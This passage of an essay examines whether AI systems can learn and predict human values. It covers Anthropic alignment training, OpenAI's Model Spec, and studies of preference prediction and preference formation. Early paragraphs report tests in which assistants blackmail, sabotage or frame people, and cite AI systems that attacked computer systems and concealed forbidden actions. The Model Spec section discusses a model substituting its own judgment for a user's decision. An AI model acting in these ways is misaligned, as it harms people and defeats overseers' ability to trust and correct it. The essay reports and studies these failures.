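The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 AI-written examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. The average rate of misbehavior across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new examples by giving the assistant an extra instruction, which they removed before training. The most effective instruction was three sentences long and described an assistant that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception, and objects openly to unjust rules but leaves the final decision to humans. The assistant behaved well in both sets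 of examples, but in the new ones it reasoned more about its ethics and values. Training on the new examples reduced the rate to about 3%.

Another set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked even better for its size. With 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material, the researchers matched the rate of around 1% that had taken about 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. Claude wrote nearly all of the new material. It invented dilemmas based on sections of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, then drafted the advice and revised it while consulting the relevant section. When the researchers left out this revision, the rate rose to 19%.

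In this training, people supplied the constitution, the design of the process, the choice of tests and a few short instructions. Accumulated human verdicts were less useful. When the researchers selected examples with a preference model that Anthropic used in feedback training, misbehavior fell less than when they kept every example in which the assistant resisted temptation. They suspect that the preference model was poor at recognizing good behavior in such situations.

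These tests concern blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, which almost everyone condemns. They suggest that a few sentences can draw out a standard a model has already learned from human writing. They are much weaker evidence that a model could tell whether Nora really wants to quit. Kutasov and colleagues also say that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that their tests can't rule out misbehavior in other situations.

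Other researchers at Anthropic have since given a less encouraging picture. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also described AI systems that had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is consistent with the finding that reasons generalize better than bare examples, but it suggests that the improvement is limited. A model that misbehaves in a new situation may still know what people would have wanted, so such failures don't show that people know more about human values than models do, though they do mean that someone has to keep looking for them.

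Fixing the failures may need fewer people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. They gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to do the same, and the best AI methods did better. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't help. But the agents had a well-defined task, which was to improve the score on a public benchmark for each fault. People had already decided that flattery was a fault and how to measure it.

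### What OpenAI leaves to the user

OpenAI relies on the Model Spec, a long public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganized the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also dropped most of its rules about style. OpenAI therefore leaves more for the model to infer.

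People still give directions at three levels. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A small group can write the Spec, but users have to say what they want with each request. These unpaid instructions are probably the largest human contribution to value specification today.

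*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on how far a model should go in guessing what people want. A model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases the user didn't foresee. But one that "privately decides" what a user really wants replaces the user's judgment with its own. OpenAI's models may consider what a user would think with more information or time, and raise it with her. They should not treat a prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

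Suppose Nora has talked to such a model for weeks about quitting, and then asks it to add cigarettes to her shopping order. Under this policy, it could remind her of her plan, but if she insisted, it should generally do as she asked. Her instruction would decide what the model does even if it thought the fourth explanation in the table was right. Letting her decide is also a normative assumption, and it doesn't depend on the model being bad at guessing what she wants. Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's position as saying that AI will outperform people, and that it should warn a person who is making a mistake but still let her make it. In that case, Nora's instruction gives the model permission, which it would need even if it had already guessed what she wanted.

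Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If he is right, the Spec helps least where people's assumptions conflict, and the model must rely there on what it learned from human writing and earlier training.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new Spec. When it tested compliance with an earlier version, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* describes how OpenAI tested an even earlier version. AI wrote test questions, experts reviewed them, and more than 1,000 users gave feedback in a pilot study. That is very few people for a document that affects every ChatGPT user. Constantin reports that, with the October update, OpenAI also invited the public to say where they disagree with the balance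 it has struck.

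## How accurately AI systems and people know people's preferences

Even if users keep the final say, an AI may be able to predict what they will decide. Many studies have measured how accurately AI systems and people make such predictions. The results are easy to misread because a prediction nearly always counts as correct if it matches the person's own answer.

Suppose Helen, the 84-year-old with the broken hip, says that she would rather go home than move into a care home. If we judge accuracy against that answer, she can't be wrong, and anyone else can at best match her. A fairer test is to ask her again a few weeks later. If her answer has changed, her first answer predicted the second poorly, and an AI or a relative may have predicted it better.

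People contradict themselves fairly often when asked to make the same choice again. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed Americans pairs of written life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. When participants saw the same pair four weeks later, they picked the same story 74% of the time. People are also inconsistent in their moral judgments. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the pairs over three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when each patient had several points in their favor.

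A good enough predictor could match a person's answers more often than she repeats them herself, although researchers often treat her consistency as a ceiling on what any predictor could achieve. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people in their study followed a settled preference about 70% of the time and otherwise chose as if at random. On that estimate, two of a person's answers to the same question both reflect her preference with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In the remaining cases they agree half the time, so they match just over 74% of the time overall. An AI that knew her settled preference perfectly would match any one of her answers with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2, or 85%. It would predict her next answer better than her last answer does, because her last answer may have been random. Repeat answers are still the best benchmark available, but an AI that scores close to them may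 still have more to learn about a person's preferences.

An AI's predictions of what Helen wants can be compared with those of a stranger, such as the care planner her family consulted, those of a close relative, such as her daughter Anna, or Helen's own forecast of what she will want or feel later. The evidence differs a good deal between these comparisons.

### AI against strangers

Abdel Haq and colleagues collected almost 30,000 choices between life stories, which varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and other details. Two people who saw the same pair chose the same story 61% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched a person's choice about 66% of the time when it answered at once, and about 68% when it reasoned first. The model can't have memorized the results, because they were unpublished when the researchers tested it.

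This comparison is a little unfair to the stranger, because she was saying which life she wanted for herself, not predicting someone else's choice. However, people who do try to predict others' choices may not do much better. *New publication in iScience* (Turhan, 2026) describes experiments at the University of Hamburg in which people predicted others' choices by using their own way of deciding, except when the other person's attitude to risk was extreme. A stranger's own choice may therefore be a reasonable substitute for her prediction. Any one person's answer is also noisy, and a vote among a dozen strangers would probably match GPT-5.4.

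Abdel Haq and colleagues also estimate that, on average, 80% of people truly prefer the same story in a pair. Because answers are noisy, only about 71% of them go to the majority's favorite. A machine that knew nothing about the individual could therefore be right about 71% of the time by always naming that favorite. GPT-5.4 is already close to doing this, as the researchers estimate that it identifies the majority's preference in 86 to 92% of pairs. Getting from 71% toward 85% would require knowing how respondents differ, and the researchers say their study can't establish whether an AI knows this.

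Averages are also easier to predict than individuals because errors cancel. If an AI guesses ten points too high for half of a group and ten too low for the other half, it gets the group's average exactly right and every member wrong. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes a 2026 study in Nature by Ashokkumar and colleagues, which found that language models predict the outcomes of many social science experiments surprisingly well. Those outcomes are mostly differences between the averages of two groups. Such a prediction could help a government estimate how the public will respond to a new leaflet, but it wouldn't help Anna choose for her mother.

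AI systems get even people's average preferences only roughly right when economists look at how people trade one good against another. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning, its valuations of a longer life and of avoiding hardship at work, measured in income, were within 50% of people's. Reasoning first improved its predictions of choices but made its valuations less accurate.

### From the average to one person

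The best-known attempt to predict individuals is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. Participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the work) what one participant had said and told it to answer new questions as that person would. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, the share of correct predictions was as follows.

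| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| Her interview | 69.4% |
| Her interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model also trained on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| Her own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A model given someone's age, sex, race and politics did barely better than one that gave everybody the most popular answer. Adding the interview and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the most popular answer and the consistency of people's own answers.

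An earlier version of this work became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is the simulations' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Such ratios make weak predictors look more accurate than they are. On the current figures, always guessing the most popular answer would score 75% by this measure, even though it uses no information about the individual.

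The simulations also predicted personality well. Their estimates of five standard traits correlated with people's scores at 0.86, compared with 0.73 for estimates from demographics alone and 0.95 for people's own scores when they retook the test. But they did badly on the games, in which participants decided how much money to share or whether to trust a partner. More information about a person didn't help, and no prompt-based simulation did better than guessing the average choice. The simulated players stuck too closely to whatever earned the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves, which may be a poor guide to what they do when money or reputation is at stake.

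A larger test in 2025 found that language models predicted individuals much less accurately. It used digital twins, which are language models given a great deal of information about one real person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites an average accuracy of 71.7% for the first twins built from the public dataset Twin-2K-500, or about 88% of people's consistency in repeating their own answers. In the larger test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited people from that dataset back for 19 new studies on subjects such as luxury goods, privacy and hiring algorithms. Each twin had one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and answered the same new questions as that person.

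Peng and colleagues scored each digital twin's answer by how close it was to the person's own answer. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, a model with no information about anyone scored 0.734, and a model with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers therefore raised the score by only 0.002 over giving it the demographic facts.

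The twins did slightly better on correlation, which measures whether people who answered higher than others had twins that did so too. The average correlation across 164 outcomes was 0.20 for the full twins and 0.15 for the demographic ones, so the extra information helped to tell people apart. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. The twins' average answers weren't especially accurate either. On a typical question, their average was about as far from the true average as a survey of ten people would be.

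Several differences may explain why Park's simulations did so much better. People naturally reveal their attitudes to religion, family and politics when they tell their life stories, but few mention anything that bears on how they would respond to a hiring algorithm. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the interview, but they estimate that participants had still stated the answer to about one question in ten during the interview and given grounds for inferring four in ten more. Park's model is also newer. Park and colleagues checked whether one of Peng's main complaints, that a twin resembles a generic chatbot more than its human, applied to their simulations. It applied to those built on demographics, but those built on interviews and surveys agreed with their human 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time.

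AI systems can predict an individual's preferences when given the right information, but it is easy to mistake accuracy about people on average for accuracy about that individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, found that models given samples of a person's writing often had low average error even though their predictions stayed close to what they would have guessed for anyone. The clearest exception was GPT-4, now an old model, and only for some traits.

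Studies of moral choices suggest that part of the trouble is how people use language models. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers showed language models 20 of a person's choices between kidney patients and asked the models to predict that person's other choices. The examples made little or no difference. But a small neural network trained on the same 20 choices correctly predicted 82% of the person's other choices, or 76% when people could also decline to decide. The 20 choices therefore contained enough information to tell people apart, but the language models failed to use it.

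Predictors like this do worse with people whose views shift. Keswani and colleagues fitted simple models to each participant's kidney allocation choices and found error rates 5 to 16% higher for the least consistent people. The errors for those people also grew over the roughly two weeks of the study. Some participants seemed to be simplifying how they decided, for instance by considering fewer facts about each patient, while others seemed only to waver. A machine that observes only choices has trouble distinguishing a change of mind from a lapse of attention, so someone would have to keep asking people about their views.

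### Groups and cultures

An AI that predicts people's preferences accurately on average may still be less accurate for some groups. In Park and colleagues' study, simulations based on demographics were 7.9 percentage points more accurate for the best-predicted political group than for the worst. Using interviews and surveys together reduced this gap to 5.2 points, which matched the difference in the groups' own consistency. It also reduced the gaps by education and income, which Peng and colleagues had found among digital twins. The gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and using interviews alone widened the racial gap by 1.8 points. Accuracy barely differed by gender.

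These gaps are modest, but they were measured in people who sat through a long interview and answered surveys about themselves. An AI that learns from existing records depends on whose wishes those records contain. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have an order against resuscitation. This partly reflects different wishes and partly a historical mistrust of medicine. An AI trained on the orders would learn the difference but not the reasons for it, and it might recommend resuscitation for a Black patient who didn't want it but had never trusted a doctor enough to refuse it.

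Much less is known about other cultures. Park and colleagues worked entirely in English, and they leave open whether their method would do as well in other languages. Abdel Haq and colleagues' finding is about what Americans want from life. Language models are trained on far more text about Americans than about most other people, so they probably predict the choices of Ethiopians, for example, less accurately.

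### AI against close relatives

When a patient can't speak for herself, doctors in most American states turn to a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarizes a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues of 16 studies that tested how well relatives and other representatives predict those choices. The studies asked patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in hypothetical situations, and separately asked their representatives to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, the predictions were right 68% of the time.

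*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives an uncertainty range of 63 to 72% for this figure. Relatives were more accurate when the scenario involved the patient's current health (79%) than when it involved dementia (58%), which is one of the main reasons relatives have to decide. Representatives whom patients had picked were no more accurate than the next of kin, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than either.

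*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found similar agreement, with a median of 71% and half of the results between 64% and 75%. It is less clear whether discussing preferences improves accuracy. The 2006 review found that it didn't, and *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which couples who had planned ahead for medical care were no better at reporting each other's wishes. But the later review includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which those who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

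Raw accuracy may even exaggerate what relatives know. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs of patients and relatives who considered what to do after a stroke. In one scenario, relatives were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug, but 97.5% of patients wanted it, so always guessing yes would have been more accurate. In another, relatives were right 87% of the time about whether the patient would want a procedure to remove the clot, while always guessing no would have been right 90.5% of the time. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 in the study. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes relatives as no better than chance, which seems too harsh for the literature as a whole but about right for the stroke study.

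Relatives seem to misjudge a person's wishes partly because they choose what they would want for themselves. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own. Some of their mistakes may have come from having a different attitude to risk than their partner. This fits the Hamburg finding that people predict others' decisions by considering how they make their own.

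Shalowitz and colleagues also compared relatives with a non-AI rule based on opinion surveys of Americans in general. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterward. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time, and the relatives, who had known the patient for decades, were right 78.4% of the time. These scenarios were easier than average, and when one described the patient's prospects only vaguely, the researchers had to decide whether it counted as hopeful.

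In principle, a trained predictor can do somewhat better than this kind of rule because it can account for differences between patients. The Technical University of Munich's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes what its researchers call the first proof of concept. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time, though this result concerns a single question.

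Others want to go further and model the individual patient. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends a proposal to train a language model on a person's own writings and records, so that it could predict their choice from their own values and not only from those of similar people. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. As the stroke study shows, such a figure means little until it is compared with the accuracy of relatives, and of a rule that ignores the individual, on the same questions.

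No predictor of this kind can be right every time, because patients change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their wishes for end-of-life care in ways that were hard to foresee. An AI that knew exactly what Helen wanted at 84 might be wrong about what she would want at 88, and so might Anna.

Relatives also have unusually little evidence of what a person would want when it comes to life support. Anna has seen her mother choose meals, friends and holidays for fifty years, but never whether to stay on a ventilator. The medical studies may therefore understate how well relatives know one another's everyday wants. Comparisons outside medicine are harder to interpret. The University of Michigan's announcement *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* describes a study in which AI read or listened to the words of more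 than 160 people, such as short daily video diaries, and filled in personality questionnaires for them. Its answers were close to people's own. The announcement states that AI often matched these self-ratings better than friends and family did, but later states that the study did not test this comparison. The researchers may have compared their results with earlier studies of friends and family, which would be much weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

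### AI against the person's own forecast

Helen can say what she wants now far better than anyone else can. Her advantage is smaller when she has to explain why she wants it, or predict what she will choose later or how she will feel about it.

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know the reasons for their own choices. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard about an experiment tended to guess the same reasons that participants gave. They concluded that people explain their own behavior largely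 with theories that everybody shares. If so, a language model trained on text full of those theories could explain a person's choice about as well as that person can.

Later critics, including Ben Newell and David Shanks, argued that the stocking experiment shows less than this. Shoppers probably looked at the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one if it seemed at least as good as the others. Position then affected which pair they thought was best, and a shopper who said she chose a pair for its quality was giving her actual reason. The claim that people overlook some influences on their choices has lasted better than the claim that they can't observe their own reasons at all.

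Newer research on AI supports the modest claim. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people mostly wanted an AI to draft emails that would take effort to write, but believed their choice depended on urgency. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews evidence that people who rate chatbots' answers reward length, confidence and agreement with their own views, even when they are supposed to be judging something else. A machine could in principle detect these patterns and predict what a user will reward better than she can. But in the email study, the best statistical model predicted only 59.7% of people's preferences from the features of the emails, so knowing that people misjudge their reasons didn't make their preferences easy to predict.

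The choice blindness experiments seem more alarming. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of face photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had.

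Researchers have since found the same effect with jam, tea and answers to political questions, so it isn't specific to faces. But it depends on how people attend to their choice. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the photographs, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants describe in detail how they had decided. For those choices, participants detected 80% of the swaps. The choices also mattered very little to participants, and some may hardly have had a preference to remember. Helen would notice if an ambulance took her to the care home after she had asked to go home. The experiments still give reason not to treat a fluent explanation as proof that someone knows what she wants, which is a problem for any person or machine that learns values by interviewing people.

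People also mispredict what they will choose. The University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026) describes a model that explained the behavior of about 90% of participants in an experiment on planning. They acted as if they might make mistakes later, though they almost never did, and gave too little weight to payoffs they had not yet experienced. Because these errors are regular, a machine could learn to correct them.

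Psychologists have studied errors in forecasting feelings for much longer. Early work found that people overestimate how strongly and how long events will affect them, a tendency called the impact bias. This result has become less certain. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* points out that in other studies, people underestimated their feelings or predicted them correctly. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* cites an argument by Levine and colleagues that much of the bias comes from the wording of the questions. People may correctly predict how they will feel about an event, such as a lost election, but appear wrong because researchers later ask how they feel in general.

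In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 adults to forecast each evening for a week how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100. The participants also reported their feelings up to nine times a day. On average, they overestimated their positive feelings by only two or three points. They were worse at foreseeing which days would be unusual. When someone expected the next day to be ten points better than her average day, it was only about three points better. Forecasts for a whole week were too gloomy. People expected negative feelings of about 40, reported an average of 24 during the week, and afterward remembered it as 32.

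A person therefore knows roughly how happy she usually is, which is most of what she needs to forecast how she will feel on an ordinary day. But moving into a care home is far from ordinary, and Helen might well make a better forecast from records of how thousands of other residents felt after a year than from her imagination. The Michigan researchers found that AI could predict people's daily emotions to some extent from their own words. But to show that AI beats self-knowledge, a study would need to have both an AI and a person forecast how that person will feel about the same real decision.

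### Who is ahead, and how the gap is moving

AI predicts people's preferences better than strangers do, at least for Americans. It predicts the typical person's choice between two lives better than another individual's choice does, and given an interview with someone, it can predict that person's preferences much better than by assuming they are typical. A human professional who read the same interview might do as well, but Park and colleagues didn't test this. The professional would also have to read two hours of conversation for every client, while the AI could do so in seconds. The gap between AI and people whose job is to know what strangers want will probably widen.

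AI predicts people's preferences about life support as accurately as close relatives do, or slightly more accurately. This is mainly because relatives know so little about these preferences that a one-sentence rule already matched their accuracy in 2007. Relatives' accuracy has stayed at around 70% for decades, while AI predictors are likely to improve as they get more data. Relatives probably still predict everyday preferences better, because they have seen so much that nobody wrote down. That lead would shrink for anyone who let an AI listen to them all day.

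People still know themselves better than AI does. On survey questions, the best simulations are 4 to 7 points behind people's own consistency, but the gap is wide on decisions with real money. Better models alone are narrowing the gap slowly. Simulations based only on interviews reached 85% of people's own consistency in the first version of Park's study and 87% in the current one, several generations of models later, although the researchers also changed the questions. Extra information also helps less and less. When Park and colleagues removed four fifths of each interview, accuracy fell by only about two points. AI is most likely to overtake people at forecasting their own feelings after large, unfamiliar changes.

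## Preferences that form only as people choose

Some preferences may not exist until a person has compared her options, in which case she would always have to take part in forming them. This is the strongest case for a permanent human role, and it doesn't require people to know anything that AI doesn't. Researchers who score predictions against people's answers assume instead that people had those preferences before anyone asked. Helen's decision to go home and make it work was one example of a preference formed by choosing, and psychologists have found others in much less important choices.

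### Answers that depend on the question

*The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 paper by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reviews evidence that people often build their preferences while answering questions about them. It opens with a joke in which one baseball umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and a third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

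Much of the evidence favors the view that preferences form only as people choose. In a Las Vegas casino, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and gamblers chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to attend mainly to the odds when they choose and to the amounts when they name a price. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, designed experiments to discredit this finding but reproduced it.

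The same thing happens with more serious questions. In another study that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a highway safety program that saved more lives over one that saved fewer but cost less per life. Other people saw the same two programs with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the programs equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives.

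These results are evidence against the idea that everyone has a complete ranking of options that a good enough observer could discover. But preferences people form as they choose can still be predictable. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the reversals before they found them, and an AI that knew which question a gambler would face could do the same. Its only difficulty would be saying which bet the gambler really preferred, which he would also find difficult.

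Economists eventually made the preference reversals disappear in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Those traders may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or only learned to be consistent. Either way they needed practice, which is easy to get with small bets but not with most of life's large decisions.

### Experiences nobody can preview

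In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula has invited you to become a vampire. Your vampire friends all recommend it, but you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and by then you will care about different things. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she couldn't learn any other way and also changes some of her core preferences. Her real-life examples include emigrating, joining the military and having a child.

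Paul thinks a woman deciding whether to have a child should ask parents, doctors and scientists, but says they can tell her only what parenthood was like for others. Imagining parenthood more carefully won't solve the problem, because she lacks the experience she would need to imagine it. Parenthood may also change her so much that she welcomes a life she would once have turned down. Villiger notes in *Transformative Experience* that this is why the argument matters for decision theory, where people are usually supposed to choose by weighing how good each outcome would be for them.

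If Paul's argument is right, the woman is as limited as an AI in what she can know about her future. Like Helen before a move to the care home, she may learn more from records of how others felt than from her own imagination. But only she can live through the experience and become the person who judges it.

### Targets that emerge during the work

Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to ordinary work with AI in *The Boundaries of Automation*. They distinguish three reasons people might still take part once AI can do without their help.

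| Ground | Example | Effect of better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical or complementary | An AI proposes recipes and people taste them | Removes the ground, unless some useful difference between people and AI remains |
| Normative or developmental | A doctor authorizes a treatment she must answer for, or a student works through a proof to learn from it | None, as long as people value taking part |
| Emergence | A person works out what she is after while looking at drafts | None |

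Fourati and colleagues base their argument on emergence. They argue that emergence follows from the nature of certain tasks, so it would remain even if AI were better at everything and people no longer cared about being involved. They don't rely on the technical ground, because an AI might find good recipes without being able to taste.

By a target they mean the standard that determines, at least partly, what counts as success. In ordinary optimization the target stays fixed while successive drafts come closer to it. Fourati and colleagues let the target change as well:

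Gₜ₊₁ = Φ(Hₜ).

Here Gₜ₊₁ is the target in the next round, Hₜ is the history of the interaction so far, including every draft and reaction, and Φ is the process that produces the new target from that history. A person's next target may therefore depend on which drafts she saw and in what order, as well as on what she first asked for. The equation describes this claim but isn't evidence for it, because it puts no restrictions on Φ and so also fits a person whose target never changes.

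Their main example is a user, whom we can call Rosa, who asks an AI for a picture of a modern coffee shop. If she asks for a brighter image, she changes only the picture. If she asks for several rough versions from different angles, she changes how the AI works. But after looking at the pictures, she says she has realized she wants a warm, quiet neighborhood café. She has now changed the standard for judging the pictures, so even a perfect picture of a modern coffee shop would no longer meet it.

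The pictures may have revealed a target that Rosa already had but couldn't put into words. They may have refined a vague one, as when a researcher who wants to write a persuasive paper gradually works out that it must be clear, rigorous and accessible. Or they may have constituted the target, which is Fourati and colleagues' term for helping to form or replace the standard itself. For example, a designer might set out to make something minimalist and, after seeing some alternatives, come to care more about accessibility.

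The difference matters because a good enough AI could have guessed a target that already existed and that Rosa just hadn't put into words. Fourati and colleagues accept this. Their argument is strongest for constituted targets, which form only as people choose, but these are hard to identify. Rosa's word "realized" suggests that she discovered a preference she already had, but people are unreliable at reporting where their choices come from.

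Fourati and colleagues suggest testing whether people who start with similar aims but see different series of drafts end up with different standards. The casino study is a rough version of this test, since the same gambler ranked the bets differently depending on the question. Fourati and colleagues don't run the test themselves, and they warn that ordinary changes of mind could produce the same pattern.

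### An AI that skips to the end

If an AI predicted that Rosa would end up wanting the quiet café and drew it straight away, she would seem to have nothing left to do.

Fourati and colleagues reply that such predictions are very hard to make, because each round changes the conditions for the next and small errors build up. They illustrate this with a model in which the target can take only two values, say modern and quiet. In each round it switches with probability ε, for reasons that nobody can observe in advance. The chance of predicting the whole path over T rounds is then at most

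(1 − ε)^T.

If each step is 95% predictable, this comes to about 36% after 20 rounds and 0.6% after 100.

But Rosa only wants a picture she likes, so the AI needs to predict where she ends up, not every step on the way. That is also hard in this model. The best guess about her final target is right with probability (1 + (1 − 2ε)^T)/2, which is about 56% after 20 rounds, barely better than a coin toss. The guess is this poor because the model makes her equally likely to switch in either direction, so she never has a reason to settle.

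People who stop liking an idea often have a lasting reason. Suppose that in each round Rosa has a 20% chance of switching from modern to quiet, but only a 1% chance of switching back. Even the most likely path over 20 rounds now has only about a 17% chance of occurring, but an AI that predicts she will end up with the quiet café will be right about 94% of the time. So an AI can sometimes predict Rosa's final choice without being able to predict her path to it. Fourati and colleagues also concede that an AI could know how likely each path is. It could then draw both cafés and ask Rosa to pick one, which would take her a few seconds.

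They also point out that some people never settle on a target, so there is no final answer to predict. This is plausible for a scientist who keeps revising what she wants to explain. But Rosa presumably needs her picture by some date, so the AI only has to predict what she will want then.

A more interesting reply is that even if the AI correctly predicts Rosa would want the quiet café after ten drafts, she may reject it if she sees it first, because she hasn't made the comparisons that would have made it appealing. This must be true of some choices, but Fourati and colleagues offer no data on how many. People also sometimes immediately like things they would never have thought to ask for.

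The AI could take a simpler shortcut and skip the drafts. If Rosa's taste changes only because she sees them, then without them she would still want a modern coffee shop, and the AI could give her a good one. She wouldn't miss the quiet café because she would never have wanted it. To argue that she had lost something, one would have to show that seeing the drafts would have improved her taste, not just changed it.

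Finally, the AI might show her the quiet café with an explanation good enough to persuade her. Fourati and colleagues answer that the explanation would take the place of the missing drafts. It might point out something she had overlooked or change her priorities. She would still be forming her target, but in a process "compressed into a single persuasive exchange".

This reply preserves the claim that Rosa has to take part, but it makes her part very small. If she only has to read a paragraph the AI wrote and agree with it, the part that will always need a human may take her only a minute.

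### A role for the person served

If the emergence argument holds, the AI can't form Rosa's preference for her at all, which gives her a stronger advantage than the lower opportunity cost in Ricardo's theorem. But the argument applies only to the person whose preference it is. Rosa doesn't need to spend long forming it, or to know more than the AI about cafés or even about herself. She also earns nothing from forming it, because she is the customer.

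Like Helen's care planner, a professional could only help Rosa form her preference. Slovic cites a proposal that people who design surveys about the value of clean air or wetlands should act as architects who help build people's values, not as archaeologists who dig them up. He also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that doctors help to construct their patients' preferences and must do so without dominating them. Professionals earn money from this help today, but an AI can also lay out options, ask questions and point out trade-offs, and the emergence argument gives no reason to expect that professionals will keep this work.

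Paid work is more likely to last where employees have to form their own standards as they work. A magazine's art editor, for example, works out what she wants from a cover while she looks at drafts, and the magazine pays her to do it. Fourati and colleagues extend their argument to teams and organizations, whose members have to negotiate a shared target. However, the magazine could also let an AI choose covers by predicted sales, which wouldn't require an editor to form a view, so she keeps her job only if the owners want her judgment to count.

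### When the AI shapes the want it serves

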